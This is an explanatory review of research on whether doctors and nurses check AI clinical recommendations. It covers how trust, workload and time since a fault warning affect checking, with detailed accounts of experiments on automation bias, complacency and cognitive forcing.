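# Clinicians' willingness to check AI recommendations: the effects of trust, workload and time since a fault was announced

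## What checking an AI recommendation involves, and what is claimed about it

Hospitals use software that recommends a diagnosis, a drug or a next step, and they rely on doctors and nurses to notice when it is wrong. Suppose a hospital has such a tool for chest X-rays. In March, the radiology department emails its doctors that the tool tends to miss a small pneumothorax, which is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. For a few weeks, the doctors check the edges of every lung themselves. In June, near the end of a crowded clinic, one of the doctors who read the email glances at an X-ray that the tool has marked "normal" and agrees. A pneumothorax is visible on the X-ray, but the doctor misses it and sends home a patient whose lung has begun to collapse.

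Checking, or verification, means looking at evidence independent of a recommendation to see whether the recommendation is right. Here the evidence was the X-ray itself; elsewhere it may be the patient, a laboratory result or a drug reference. Clinicians' willingness to check is how much effort they choose to spend on it. The claim is that this willingness falls as trust in the software rises, as workload rises, and as time passes after a problem notification, a message telling users that a system has a known fault.

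Each part has a plausible mechanism. Checking takes time and helps only when there is an error to find, so a clinician who thinks errors are rare has less reason to check. In the formal model of *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a lower believed error rate always means less checking. *Evaluating Fiscal Credibility Through the Lens of Durability*, a 2026 paper on AI-written clinical notes, suggests that clinicians have a "finite verification budget", and workload (the demands on a person's time and attention, from the task and from everything else) reduces it. The notification raises the reader's estimate of how often the software fails, but that estimate can fall again as the reader forgets the message or as weeks pass without a visible failure.

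These claims are a hypothesis about the direction of each effect. They leave open how large each effect is, whether it appears gradually or all at once, and whether a heavy workload reduces checking more when trust is already high. Hospitals have no measured curve for estimating the percentage by which checking drops each month, and no published study appears to have measured all three influences together in clinicians.

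The three parts may not be separate. Between March and June, the doctor in the example may have forgotten the email. Or the doctor may remember it but have seen four hundred correct readings since, in which case time mattered only because it allowed trust to recover. A reminder helps someone who has forgotten, but it gives little new information to someone who remembers the warning and has decided that the fault is rare. The clinic was also crowded that afternoon, and workload alone might explain the whole episode.

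Checking less is sometimes justified. If the vendor had repaired the tool in April, the doctors would have been right to check it less. Complacency here means checking an automated system less than its real failure rate warrants, so nobody can identify it without knowing something about that rate.

### Willingness and skill, trust and reliance

A clinician can miss an error by not looking for it or by looking and not recognising it, and only the failure to look is a matter of willingness. *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (Lyell and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment in which 120 Australian medical students in their last two years of study prescribed for simulated patients, using software with a built-in drug reference. Every list of requested medicines included one that was dangerous for that patient. In some scenarios the software's alerts were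 wrong. The researchers had warned the students that this could happen and had told them to believe the reference over the alert. Even so, 46% of participants in the wrong-alert scenarios missed the dangerous drug despite opening the reference they needed to identify it.

The figure was still 35% with the alerts switched off, so trust in the software does not explain all of the failures. Even if a hospital persuaded every doctor to open the right page, some errors would still get through.

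After looking at a recommendation and recognising a problem, a clinician still has to object to it. Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician in the loop*, describe an endocrinologist who judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. To override the tool, the doctor must write a justification for not doing a biopsy and risk liability if the tool is right. Under those conditions, a doctor might well give in even without much trust in the tool.

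Trust is a person's belief that the system will be right, while reliance is what the person does with the advice, whatever trust they report. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a 2026 pilot experiment in which most participants were nurses, participants gave wrong recommendations lower trust scores than right ones but still accepted half of the wrong ones. These results are aggregate, so they do not prove that anyone spotted an error and then accepted it, but they do make it unsafe to infer behaviour from a questionnaire.

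### Errors of omission and commission

The terms for these failures come from aviation. In the 1990s the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied how pilots and other people used automated aids. They described automation bias, in which people use a system's output as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". They divided the resulting mistakes into two kinds.

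An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. Students tested by Lyell and colleagues made this error when they prescribed a dangerous drug and no alert appeared. A commission error is following the system's wrong advice, as the same students did when they withheld a safe medicine because of a false alert. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in infectious-disease medicine, cites a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had wrongly read as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and in 10% this led to unnecessary treatment with rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

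The missed pneumothorax has features of both kinds of error. The tool failed to flag a problem, which makes it an omission error, but it also displayed the word "normal", and the doctor followed it. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, automation bias is reportedly strongest when a machine advises that a case is normal, so such outputs may deserve particular suspicion.

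Complacency was studied separately, mostly in experiments where people monitored an automated system while doing something else. In 2010 Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey combined the two literatures in a paper that is still the usual starting point. They argued that complacency and automation bias overlap because both depend on where people direct their attention. Complacency occurs when other tasks compete with the automated one, and experts are prone to both. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when a purported AI suggestion was right. When it was wrong, they rated 46% correctly, and less experienced radiologists rated between 20% and 25% correctly.

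Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011; in print 2012) reviewed the question with healthcare in mind in *Automation bias*. They found 74 relevant studies among nearly 14,000 papers from several fields. Trust and confidence influenced automation bias, as did workload, task complexity and time pressure. The parts of the claim about trust and workload have therefore had credible support for over a decade. The reviewers do not list time since a warning as an influence in their summary, so evidence for it has to come from other kinds of research.

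### Three declines that run on different clocks

People use the phrase "vigilance wears off" loosely to describe a decline in any of at least three different things, and evidence that one declines is not evidence that the others do.

People watching a display for rare signals detect fewer of them as time passes, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Norman Mackworth found this decline within the first half-hour of watching in his experiments in the 1940s. It can occur without any trust in a machine, and a break helps.

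Over days to months, clinicians who see the software get case after case right become complacent and look less closely at the next one. A visible failure might reverse this, but a night's sleep will not, because the cause is not fatigue.

A warning becomes less effective over weeks to years. Some readers forget it. Others remember it but discount it, perhaps assuming that somebody has fixed the fault or that it concerns other people's patients. A hospital can also lose a warning through staff turnover, even if nobody forgets it, because the junior doctors who received the email leave and their successors never see it.

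Official and academic writing confuses complacency with vigilance decrement and fatigue. A brief from AHRQ, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, uses "vigilance decrement" for clinicians becoming less watchful because the AI rarely errs, which in older usage is complacency. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* lists three conditions under which clinicians are least likely to catch errors: a generally reliable system, several tasks at once, and the end of a shift. It classes all three as complacency, though the last sounds like ordinary fatigue. The mislabelling matters because the remedies differ. For example, shorter shifts will do little to make a doctor more watchful if they have learned over six months that the tool is nearly always right.

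### How researchers measure checking

Researchers cannot observe willingness directly, so they infer it from what people do or report, and every measure in use misses something.

The time a person spends with the independent evidence is easy to log. Lyell and colleagues recorded how long each student had the drug reference open and divided it by the total task time, to compare long scenarios with short ones. Students who missed the dangerous drug spent 24.7% of their task time in the reference, compared with 28.4% for those who caught it. The difference is small but in the expected direction. Logged time cannot be used to distinguish careful reading from slow reading or from a page left open, and the share of task time can fall because the rest of the task took longer.

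The share of relevant information that a person opens is a better measure of checking, since it shows whether they consulted the evidence that could have exposed the error. The students opened at least one reference in about 65% of scenarios, and 11 of the 120 never opened any. However, this measure doesn't show whether a person took in what they opened. It also misses checking from memory, since a student who already knows that a drug is dangerous for the patient doesn't need to open the reference. That may be why, in the simpler scenarios without alerts, students who skipped the relevant page did not make significantly more omission errors.

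Surveys rely on self-report. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* (Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues, 2026) surveyed staff at a Romanian hospital, 56 of whom used tools such as ChatGPT for clinical documents at least weekly. These users said they verified an average of 70% of outputs line by line. Those with higher trust reported verifying less (a rank correlation of −0.31, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relation), which modestly supports the first part of the claim. Because everyone answered at a single point in time, the survey can't show whether trust reduced checking or whether people who seldom checked noticed fewer errors and so trusted the tools more. The reported verification may also not be checking in the sense defined above, since someone can read a draft discharge letter line by line without comparing it with the patient's record.

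Counting the errors that people catch has the advantage of measuring what patients care about. It works when an experimenter controls the errors, as in a study of physicians whose heart-sound AI grew steadily worse. In ordinary practice an escaped error, one that gets past the human check, often leaves no trace, so nobody knows how many there were to catch. The count also lumps together looking, recognising and objecting. And it can flatter people who object to everything. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, approach the matter through signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones from the general readiness to object. The standard index of ability is

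d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the share of wrong outputs that a person rejects, F is the share of right outputs that the same person rejects, and z converts a proportion into standard deviations on the normal curve. Take two doctors who each reject 60% of wrong outputs. Dr A also rejects 5% of the right ones and Dr B rejects 40%. Their catch rates are identical, yet d′ is about 1.9 for Dr A and 0.5 for Dr B, who is doing little better than guessing. Even d′ does not isolate willingness, because a low value may mean that the doctor never looked or that the doctor looked and could not tell.

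Trust ratings are easy to collect and therefore common. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies and found 57 that measured trust. Of these, 41 used self-report, 17 looked at behaviour, and only six related trust to whether the AI was correct. The reviewers concluded that the literature is too uneven to establish whether stated trust is higher or lower than observed reliance, or by how much. A single rating can also average over situations that feel different to the person giving it. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, a 2026 survey about software that looks for bleeding in the skull, half of 65 radiologists trusted the AI when it agreed with their own reading, but only two trusted it when it disagreed.

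### Clinician review as official policy

Health authorities rely heavily on clinicians to check AI recommendations. Toro-Tobon and colleagues point out that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs. The EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to build in measures for human oversight. AHRQ calls the clinician "the final filter", but in the same brief it doubts that people review AI output consistently.

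Toro-Tobon and colleagues think the policy is a mistake because it moves responsibility for safety from developers to doctors who already have little time or attention to spare, and because patients cannot depend on it as a failsafe. Clinicians with AI do usually outperform clinicians without it. Strong and colleagues found 87 direct comparisons, of which 76 had positive results. But a team may do better on average and still let through most of the software's errors, and we can learn little from the average about a fault that the hospital knew of in March.

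The US FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), final guidance issued in January, explains which decision-support programs are not regulated as medical devices. The X-ray tool in the example would be regulated because it analyses images. A program that recommends treatments from a patient's records may avoid regulation if it meets four criteria. One is that the software is meant to let clinicians independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on them. The FDA holds that software for urgent decisions fails this criterion because clinicians are unlikely to have time for the review, and it cites automation bias as a reason.

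The guidance accounts for one part of the claim, at least where the pressure comes from the decision itself. But the criterion concerns whether a clinician could check the recommendation. In applying it, the FDA considers urgency and the level of automation. It does not mention how long the clinician has used the software without incident, or how long ago anyone last heard of a fault in it.

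## Physicians using a heart-sound AI that gets steadily worse

Being able to check an AI's recommendations may not be enough for physicians to notice that it is failing. In an experiment with German-speaking physicians, most participants did not notice, even though they could replay the heart sounds as often as they liked.

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) gave 48 participants 40 recorded heart sounds to classify as normal or abnormal. They call all the participants physicians, though 18 were final-year medical students, 19 were residents and 11 were experienced doctors. Before starting, the participants read that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. It had correctly identified 97% of abnormal sounds and 89% of normal ones.

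The researchers took those figures from published work on a real system, but they edited the recommendations by hand. The AI was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the ten after that, and none of the last ten. Half the recordings in each block were abnormal. In the last block, the researchers also paired the sound of one recording with the picture of another, as an extra clue that something had gone badly wrong.

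Half the participants saw the AI's verdict before they heard each recording (the advice-first group). The others listened, answered and rated their confidence before seeing the verdict, and could then change their answer (the judge-first group). Judging first is a form of cognitive forcing, which means interrupting a quick decision to make a person think it through. It also let the researchers measure how well people did unaided. After every fifth recording, everyone rated the statement "I trust the system" from 1 to 5. Nobody told the participants that the AI had changed, and the paper describes no feedback on whether their answers were right.

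### Accuracy fell much further than trust

Participants' accuracy with the AI fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Their unaided answers did not get significantly worse, so harder recordings probably don't explain the drop. Average trust fell only from 3.40 to 3.03, where 3 means "neutral", so the average participant was still undecided about the AI in a block where it got everything wrong. Afterwards, six of the 48 participants (12.5%) mentioned a decline unprompted. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 (37.5%) reported one.

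| Block | AI correct | AI's errors in ten recordings | Physician with AI, against the AI alone | Physician with AI, against unaided physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 1 false alarm | Worse | No shortfall reported |
| 2 | 60% | 3 false alarms, 1 miss | Better | Worse |
| 3 | 50% | 3 false alarms, 2 misses | Better | Worse |
| 4 | 0% | 5 false alarms, 5 misses | Better | Worse |

Participants scored 81% in the first block, when copying the AI every time would have scored 90%. Following the AI's one mistake accounts for at most 10 of the 19 points they lost, so they must also have overruled some correct advice. Such shortfalls are common. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), a meta-analysis of 370 effect sizes, people with AI did not, on average, do better than whichever of the two was stronger alone.

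From the second block on, participants were more accurate than the AI because they rejected some of its bad advice. This was easy in the last block, where copying the AI would have scored zero. For patients, the comparison with physicians who have no AI matters more, and physicians already did worse with the AI than without it when it was 60% reliable. The last block is the easiest to interpret because the AI was always wrong and there were only two possible answers, so every mistake was a commission error, meaning that the participant followed wrong advice. Participants made this error on 42% of recordings.

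Participants' average accuracy could have fallen as it did even if they did not rely on the AI more, or check it less, as it got worse. Suppose they let the AI decide 26% of cases throughout and used their own judgement for the rest, and that judgement was right 78% of the time. They would score 81% with an AI that is 90% reliable and 58% with one that is always wrong, which matches the published averages. This is an illustration and not a test, because two free values can usually be made to match two averages.

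### Why judging first did not help

The two groups did about equally well overall, although Schlicker and colleagues had predicted that the judge-first group would be better at overriding bad advice. In the last block, the judge-first group got 52% right, barely better than guessing, while the advice-first group got 65%. This gap may be due to chance, since the published standard deviations give it a 95% interval of roughly −2 to 27 points, but neither comparison shows any sign of the predicted benefit.

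This failure is relevant to willingness to check because judging first makes checking compulsory. Everyone in that group had listened to the recording and committed to an answer before the AI could influence them. In the last block, the AI's answer contradicted every correct first answer and matched every incorrect one. The group's final answers were therefore worse than its first ones because participants gave up correct diagnoses to side with the AI.

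The case for cognitive forcing with AI advice rests largely on an online experiment with 199 members of the public. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, asked participants to find the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in a picture of a meal, with advice from a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. The forcing techniques made some participants answer before seeing the advice, others wait 30 seconds for it, and others click a button to see it. When the AI was wrong, participants in these three groups found the right ingredient 27% of the time, compared with 8% for those who saw the advice and an explanation immediately and 49% for those with no AI. Forcing therefore closed less than half of the gap in accuracy between immediate advice and no AI, and the experiment did not establish that answering first worked better than the other two techniques.

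Results with professionals are mixed, and some are the opposite of what the heart-sound experiment found. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested 19 veterinary radiologists on X-rays of dogs. Those who judged the X-rays before seeing the AI's advice revised only 70 of 10,560 findings, or about 5% of those on which they had disagreed with the AI. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025) had 223 dermatologists classify skin lesions before seeing AI advice. They kept their answer 86% of the time when they were right and the AI was wrong, but switched only 10% of the time when they were wrong and the AI was right. They therefore resisted good advice even more than bad advice, and the AI raised their accuracy by one percentage point.

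Expertise probably contributes to the difference. The dermatologists averaged 15 years of experience and were working within their specialty. Schlicker and colleagues' participants rated their skill at listening to hearts as 3 out of 5 on average, 46% reported no professional experience, and about one in nine worked in cardiology. The researchers found no effect of experience, but with 11 experienced doctors they could have missed anything short of a large one.

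Even where judging first reduces agreement with the AI, it may not make people better at telling good advice from bad. Fogliato and colleagues looked separately at the findings on which radiologists usually agree, where the right answer is most certain. Judging first raised accuracy from 62% to 66% when the AI was wrong and lowered it from 96% to 94% when the AI was right. The margins of error are wide, but if these figures are accurate, judging first improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than a third of the time. The heart-sound AI was wrong more often than that in the second block, and judging first still did not help.

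When the AI is good, working through a case before consulting it can lead to worse decisions. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, randomised 70 US physicians to consult a customised GPT-4 before or after working through a case themselves. Overall scores were 85% and 82%, too close to show a clear difference, but physicians who saw the AI's opinion first did about 9% better on the final diagnosis and next steps. The transcripts also suggested that the answers physicians pasted in influenced the model's supposedly independent second opinion, which would make it a poor check on those answers. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment on predicting violence in psychiatry, with 373 participants, in which three forcing techniques all failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations.

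Having doctors judge before they see the AI's output may also preserve their diagnostic skills, as Schlicker and colleagues point out. Patients seem to prefer it too. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* (2026), their aversion to diagnostic AI disappeared when the physician looked at the output only after reaching an independent view. But the evidence from clinicians that it protects against a failing tool is weak.

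### Doubting oneself before doubting the AI

Schlicker and colleagues suggest that participants began to question their own judgement before they questioned the AI. In the judge-first group, confidence in the unaided answers fell from block to block, although the answers were no less accurate. This fall was detectable by the third block, but a fall in trust was detectable only by the fourth. The researchers tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% may have led people to overestimate the system.

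For a single recording, self-doubt would have been quite rational. Take a physician who is right 80% of the time alone and believes that the AI is right 96% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, then when they disagree the AI will be the one that is right in

(0.96 × 0.20) / (0.96 × 0.20 + 0.04 × 0.80) ≈ 86%

of cases. Giving way is the better bet.

Over a whole block the same physician should have become suspicious. An AI that was 96% accurate would disagree with them on about two recordings in ten, whereas the one in the last block would disagree on eight. But a run of disagreements could mean either that the AI had got worse or that the physician was struggling with a difficult set of recordings. Without feedback, participants had little to help them tell which, and they had an impressive published accuracy figure for the AI but none for themselves.

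Studies outside medicine offer some support. In *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024), novices whose first answer conflicted with the AI's lost less confidence if they switched to its answer than if they kept their own. In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), only 26% of participants shown an overconfident AI recognised it as overconfident.

The published numbers only weakly support the claim about whether confidence or trust fell sooner. Over the experiment, confidence after seeing the advice fell by 0.35 points and trust by 0.37, nearly the same amount. A fall of a given size was easier to detect in confidence, because those ratings varied much less from person to person and participants gave them on every recording instead of every fifth. The stronger evidence is that unaided confidence fell while unaided accuracy held steady, though this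 could partly reflect tiredness, since the blocks always came in the same order.

People do not always doubt themselves when an aid gets worse. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024) had members of the public judge whether an image was mostly blue or mostly orange, then showed them an automated aid's answer. One group's self-confidence did not change when the aid's reliability fell from 100% to 50%. Those participants had read at the start that the aid was not always accurate. Perhaps people doubt themselves mainly when they are unsure of the task and have heard that the machine is excellent. Schlicker and colleagues gave everyone the same 96% figure, so their experiment cannot test this, but it would be fairly easy to repeat with a lower figure for half the participants.

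### How little trust corrects itself without notice

Nobody announced a fault, so the experiment tests whether users discover one unaided and adjust their trust. Trust fell only slightly, and some of that fall may have had nothing to do with the AI's errors, because there was no comparison group with a steady AI. Holland and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which trust declined over 300 trials even among people whose aid was improving. In their own experiment, trust did not change significantly whether the aid got better or worse, although people's tendency to adopt its answers rose or fell with its reliability.

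In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, Holland and Neyedli (2025) showed 80 people the correct answer after every trial of a similar colour task, but trust still did not follow reliability. Those who started with a reliable aid trusted it more throughout, even as its accuracy fell to chance. A missed diagnosis in a clinic might make a much stronger impression than an error in a colour task done for a few dollars. Still, these experiments give little support to the idea that trust will correct itself if doctors just keep using the tool.

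The heart-sound experiment is weaker evidence that trust reduces checking. The researchers measured trust but did not manipulate it, and they report no measure of checking effort, such as how often participants replayed a recording or how long they listened. The experiment also can't show how the effect of a warning fades over time, because participants received no warning and completed it in one sitting. Experiments with operators who have seen an aid fail address that question more directly. The last block combined wrong advice with mismatched sound and pictures, so their effects can't be separated.

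A real fault would probably be harder to spot. Suppose an AI's accuracy falls from 96% to 90%. A physician who is right 80% of the time alone would then disagree with it on 26% of cases instead of 22%. The physician would need to track more than 800 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting that change from disagreements alone, using a conventional statistical test. A hospital could collect that many cases from all its doctors far sooner, which is one reason Schlicker and colleagues want hospitals and developers to share responsibility for monitoring.

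## Doctors and nurses given wrong advice by AI: does trust predict acceptance?

In the heart-sound experiment, trust in the AI stayed close to neutral even when all of its answers were wrong, so trust ratings of the whole system were a poor guide to people's mistakes. Trust ratings of each recommendation might be more useful, because a clinician who distrusts one piece of advice can check it more carefully or reject it.

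Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses collected such ratings from 59 nurses and nine physicians in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*. Participants were recruited through a paid online panel and reported their own qualifications. Each read 21 short fictional cases, each with a diagnosis and recommendation from a language model. Eleven of the recommendations were deliberately wrong. Participants accepted or rejected each recommendation, then rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted it, how transparent it seemed and how likely they were to act on it. The trust score was the average of these three ratings. After rating each recommendation, participants learned whether it was right and won or lost ten points.

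### Lower trust in wrong advice, but half of it accepted

Trust ratings were 0.77 points lower for wrong recommendations than for right ones, after adjustment for the case and the participant. In both versions of the experiment, the first four recommendations were right and the fifth was wrong. In one version, average trust fell from 5.38 to 3.56 at the fifth case, before anyone had received feedback on it, but 28 of the 68 participants still accepted the wrong recommendation.

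Over the whole experiment, participants accepted 374 of 748 wrong recommendations (50%) and rejected 112 of 680 right ones (16%). Those rejections include 26 timeouts from a version with a 45-second limit. Without the timeouts, the rejection rate is 13%. The pooled figures give a d′ of about 1, so participants could partly tell right advice from wrong, but they leaned towards accepting.

The gap between what people believed and what they did may be smaller than it looks. In the researchers' model, a nurse with average attitudes rated right advice on an easier case at about 4.8 and wrong advice at about 4.0, the midpoint of the scale. People who are undecided about a recommendation might well accept it half the time. On this reading, wrong advice lowered trust, but not enough to make people reject the advice.

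The researchers did not test whether a participant's trust in a recommendation predicted whether that participant accepted it. Their measure of trust would make such a test hard to interpret. One of its three questions is about willingness to act, which is close to reliance. Participants also rated their trust after accepting or rejecting the recommendation on the same screen, so someone who had just clicked "accept" had a reason to give a higher rating.

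### Why trust in one case predicts trust in the next

Each extra point of trust that a participant gave one recommendation was associated with a score about 0.27 points higher for the next. Choudhury and colleagues call this analysis exploratory and do not conclude that trust carries over and makes bad advice easier to accept after a run of good advice.

One reason is that people use rating scales differently. Suppose one nurse gives everything a 6 and another gives everything a 3. Each nurse's consecutive scores will match perfectly, even though no score influenced the next. The model adjusts for characteristics such as self-confidence and intention to use AI, but those may not account for all of a person's rating habits.

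Feedback could also produce the association. A correct recommendation tends to look plausible and get a high score. The participant then learns that it was correct, which raises the next score. The model adjusted for whether the current recommendation was correct, but its listed adjustments do not include whether the previous one was, so the AI's record could have affected both scores.

To show that trust itself carries over from one case to the next, researchers would have to raise or lower it at random in one case, keep the feedback the same, and measure trust in the next. The pilot instead used two fixed sequences of cases. Trust declined over the 21 cases in one sequence and held steady in the other, so it showed no consistent trend.

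### How strongly trust and reliance are linked

In Küper and colleagues' experiment, dermatologists who trusted the AI more moved their answers further towards its advice, but trust explained only 5.8% of the variation between people. Those with higher trust also accepted more of the good advice and resisted less of the bad. The paper reports that trust explained 24% and 21% of the variation in these two outcomes, but its test statistics imply about 6% and 4%. The trust questions came after the task, so some dermatologists may have reported trusting the AI because they had just relied on it.

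The way an AI presents its advice may matter more than trust. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a 2026 study of radiology cases, physicians followed a wrong diagnosis 25% to 31% of the time when the model presented it in its standard format, and 63% to 80% of the time when it was at the top of a list of possible diagnoses.

*Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (Yan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) found a much stronger link between trust and reliance. Agentic AI here means a model that uses outside tools, such as a literature search or a clinical calculator, and shows what it did. In one case, the model was about to recommend adenosine for a racing heart, but it detected the patient's asthma, looked up the guidelines and switched to verapamil. Three US physicians reviewed 315 cases answered by OpenAI's o3 with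 its tools, o3 without them, and the older GPT-4o.

The physicians first judged the reasoning of the two versions of o3, then ranked the final answers of all three models by how willing they were to adopt them. They ranked the answer from the version with tools first in 153 of the 265 cases (58%) where they preferred its reasoning, and in one of the 50 where they rejected its reasoning.

Yan and colleagues counted a wrong answer in first place as over-reliance and a right answer in second or third place as aversion to AI.

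| Version of o3 | Wrong answers ranked first | Right answers not ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| With tools | 23.9% (49 answers) | 4.6% (5 answers) |
| Without tools | 27.4% (67 answers) | 52.9% (37 answers) |

The ranking method makes both rates hard to interpret because physicians had to put exactly one answer first in each case. If all three models were wrong, a wrong answer had to come first, even if the physician would have rejected all three in a clinic. If both versions of o3 were right, at least one of them had to count as distrusted. That probably explains much of the 52.9%, since the version with tools was right more often and usually came first when it was right. The 23.9% can't be compared with the 50% in the nurses' experiment, because participants there accepted or rejected one recommendation at a time.

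None of these studies shows that clinicians who start out trusting AI make more mistakes with it. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a 2026 review, found 11 studies that measured users' attitudes beforehand. Participants with negative attitudes agreed with the AI less, but no study had tested whether attitudes affected performance.

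### Automation bias or ordinary misinformation

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically, training that might make clinicians more careful. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations along with ordinary references. The researchers randomly assigned 22 physicians to receive the recommendations unaltered and the other 22 to receive a set with errors planted in three of the six.

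Three physicians who did not know which group each answer came from scored the answers for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and sensible next steps. The group given unaltered advice averaged 84.9% and the group given advice with planted errors averaged 73.3%, a difference of 14.0 percentage points after adjustment (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). For the leading diagnosis alone, the difference was 18.3 points. If the group averages cover all six cases, as the registered plan implies, and the errors did not lower scores on the three unaltered cases, then they lowered scores on the altered cases by about 28 points. Some physicians never saw the errors, because only about 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

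Laura Zwaan, Adam Rodman and Taro Shimizu object that this is the ordinary effect of misleading information, not automation bias. A doctor given a wrong potassium result by the laboratory may also treat the patient wrongly, and few people would call that a bias towards laboratories.

*Trust or Verify?* (2025) planned in its registration to treat a larger gap in scores between the groups as a sign of stronger automation bias. But any convincing falsehood would produce a gap, and the trial had no group that received the same errors from a human. It also had no group that worked unaided, since both groups had access to ChatGPT. The 14-point gap therefore combines the harm done by bad advice with the loss of the help that good advice gave the other group.

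Other experiments have included a condition without AI advice. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), 259 clinicians made treatment decisions about acute respiratory failure and were significantly less accurate with wrong AI predictions than with none. The nurses' experiment had no such condition, so nobody knows how many of the 374 accepted errors the participants would have made by themselves.

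To find out whether it matters that advice comes from a machine, researchers need more than an unaided comparison group. They need to give two groups the same wrong advice and tell one that it came from an AI and the other that it came from a person. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) did this with 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, well before doctors had access to chatbots. Each participant diagnosed eight chest X-rays with written advice, which was wrong for two of the X-rays. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but half of the participants read that it came from an AI and half that it came from an experienced radiologist.

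Wrong advice made diagnoses much less accurate under either label. Of the physicians in internal or emergency medicine, 42% misdiagnosed both of the X-rays that came with wrong advice, as did 28% of the radiologists. The label made no significant difference to accuracy, though the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate one. Radiologists rated the advice as lower in quality when they thought an AI had produced it, but they relied on it just as much. This is perhaps the clearest evidence that clinicians' stated opinion of AI can change without any change in how much they rely on it.

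The result supports Zwaan and colleagues, because doctors seem to defer to bad advice whoever gives it. It does not rule out automation bias, which Mosier and Skitka defined as using a system's output in place of looking for oneself, since someone can use a colleague's opinion in the same way. A misled doctor examines the evidence and reaches the wrong conclusion, while a doctor with automation bias leaves some of it unexamined. Gaube and colleagues point out that magnifying one of the harder X-rays and adjusting its contrast should have revealed the right diagnoses. A record of who used those tools, under each label and with no advice, would distinguish the two explanations better than diagnostic scores can.

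A second trial from the Pakistani team does not settle the dispute. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of them wrong. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light, derived from three other language models. That group scored 7.6 points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The lights may have prompted physicians to check the doubtful recommendations, but they also marked which ones were doubtful, so physicians could have improved by trusting the lights without checking anything.

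### Whether trust and checking are opposites

Pyae (2026), in *Verification Without Distrust*, argues that people may check out of habit, without expecting to find many mistakes. The claim that trust reduces checking assumes that they check because they are suspicious. Hospitals already have routine checks that don't imply distrust of the pharmacist, such as having two nurses check the dose of a high-risk drug.

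Pyae surveyed 153 people who often used chatbots, most of them students and none recruited as clinicians. About 37% agreed that they generally trusted a chatbot's answers, and 67% agreed that they double-checked information before acting on it. The two answers were almost uncorrelated (0.01, 95% interval −0.15 to 0.17). One participant wrote that they usually trusted the response and always checked it.

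The near-zero correlation is weak evidence that trust and checking are unrelated. Pyae measured each with a single question, and such measures are noisy enough to hide a weak relationship. Leaving out five people who gave the same answer to every question moved the correlation to −0.12 (interval −0.28 to 0.04). The Romanian hospital survey found a correlation of −0.31 among 56 users, and a sample of that size gives an interval of roughly −0.53 to −0.05. Both surveys are therefore compatible with the same weak tendency for people who trust AI more to check it less. Pyae claims only to have ruled out a moderate or strong tendency.

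A correlation across people also doesn't show whether each person checks less as their trust grows, which is what the claim about clinicians predicts. Careful people may check often, find that the tool is usually right and come to trust it for that reason. A survey would show them as high in both trust and checking, even if each of them now checked less than before. To test the claim, researchers would have to follow the same people over time, or change their trust experimentally and record what they look at.

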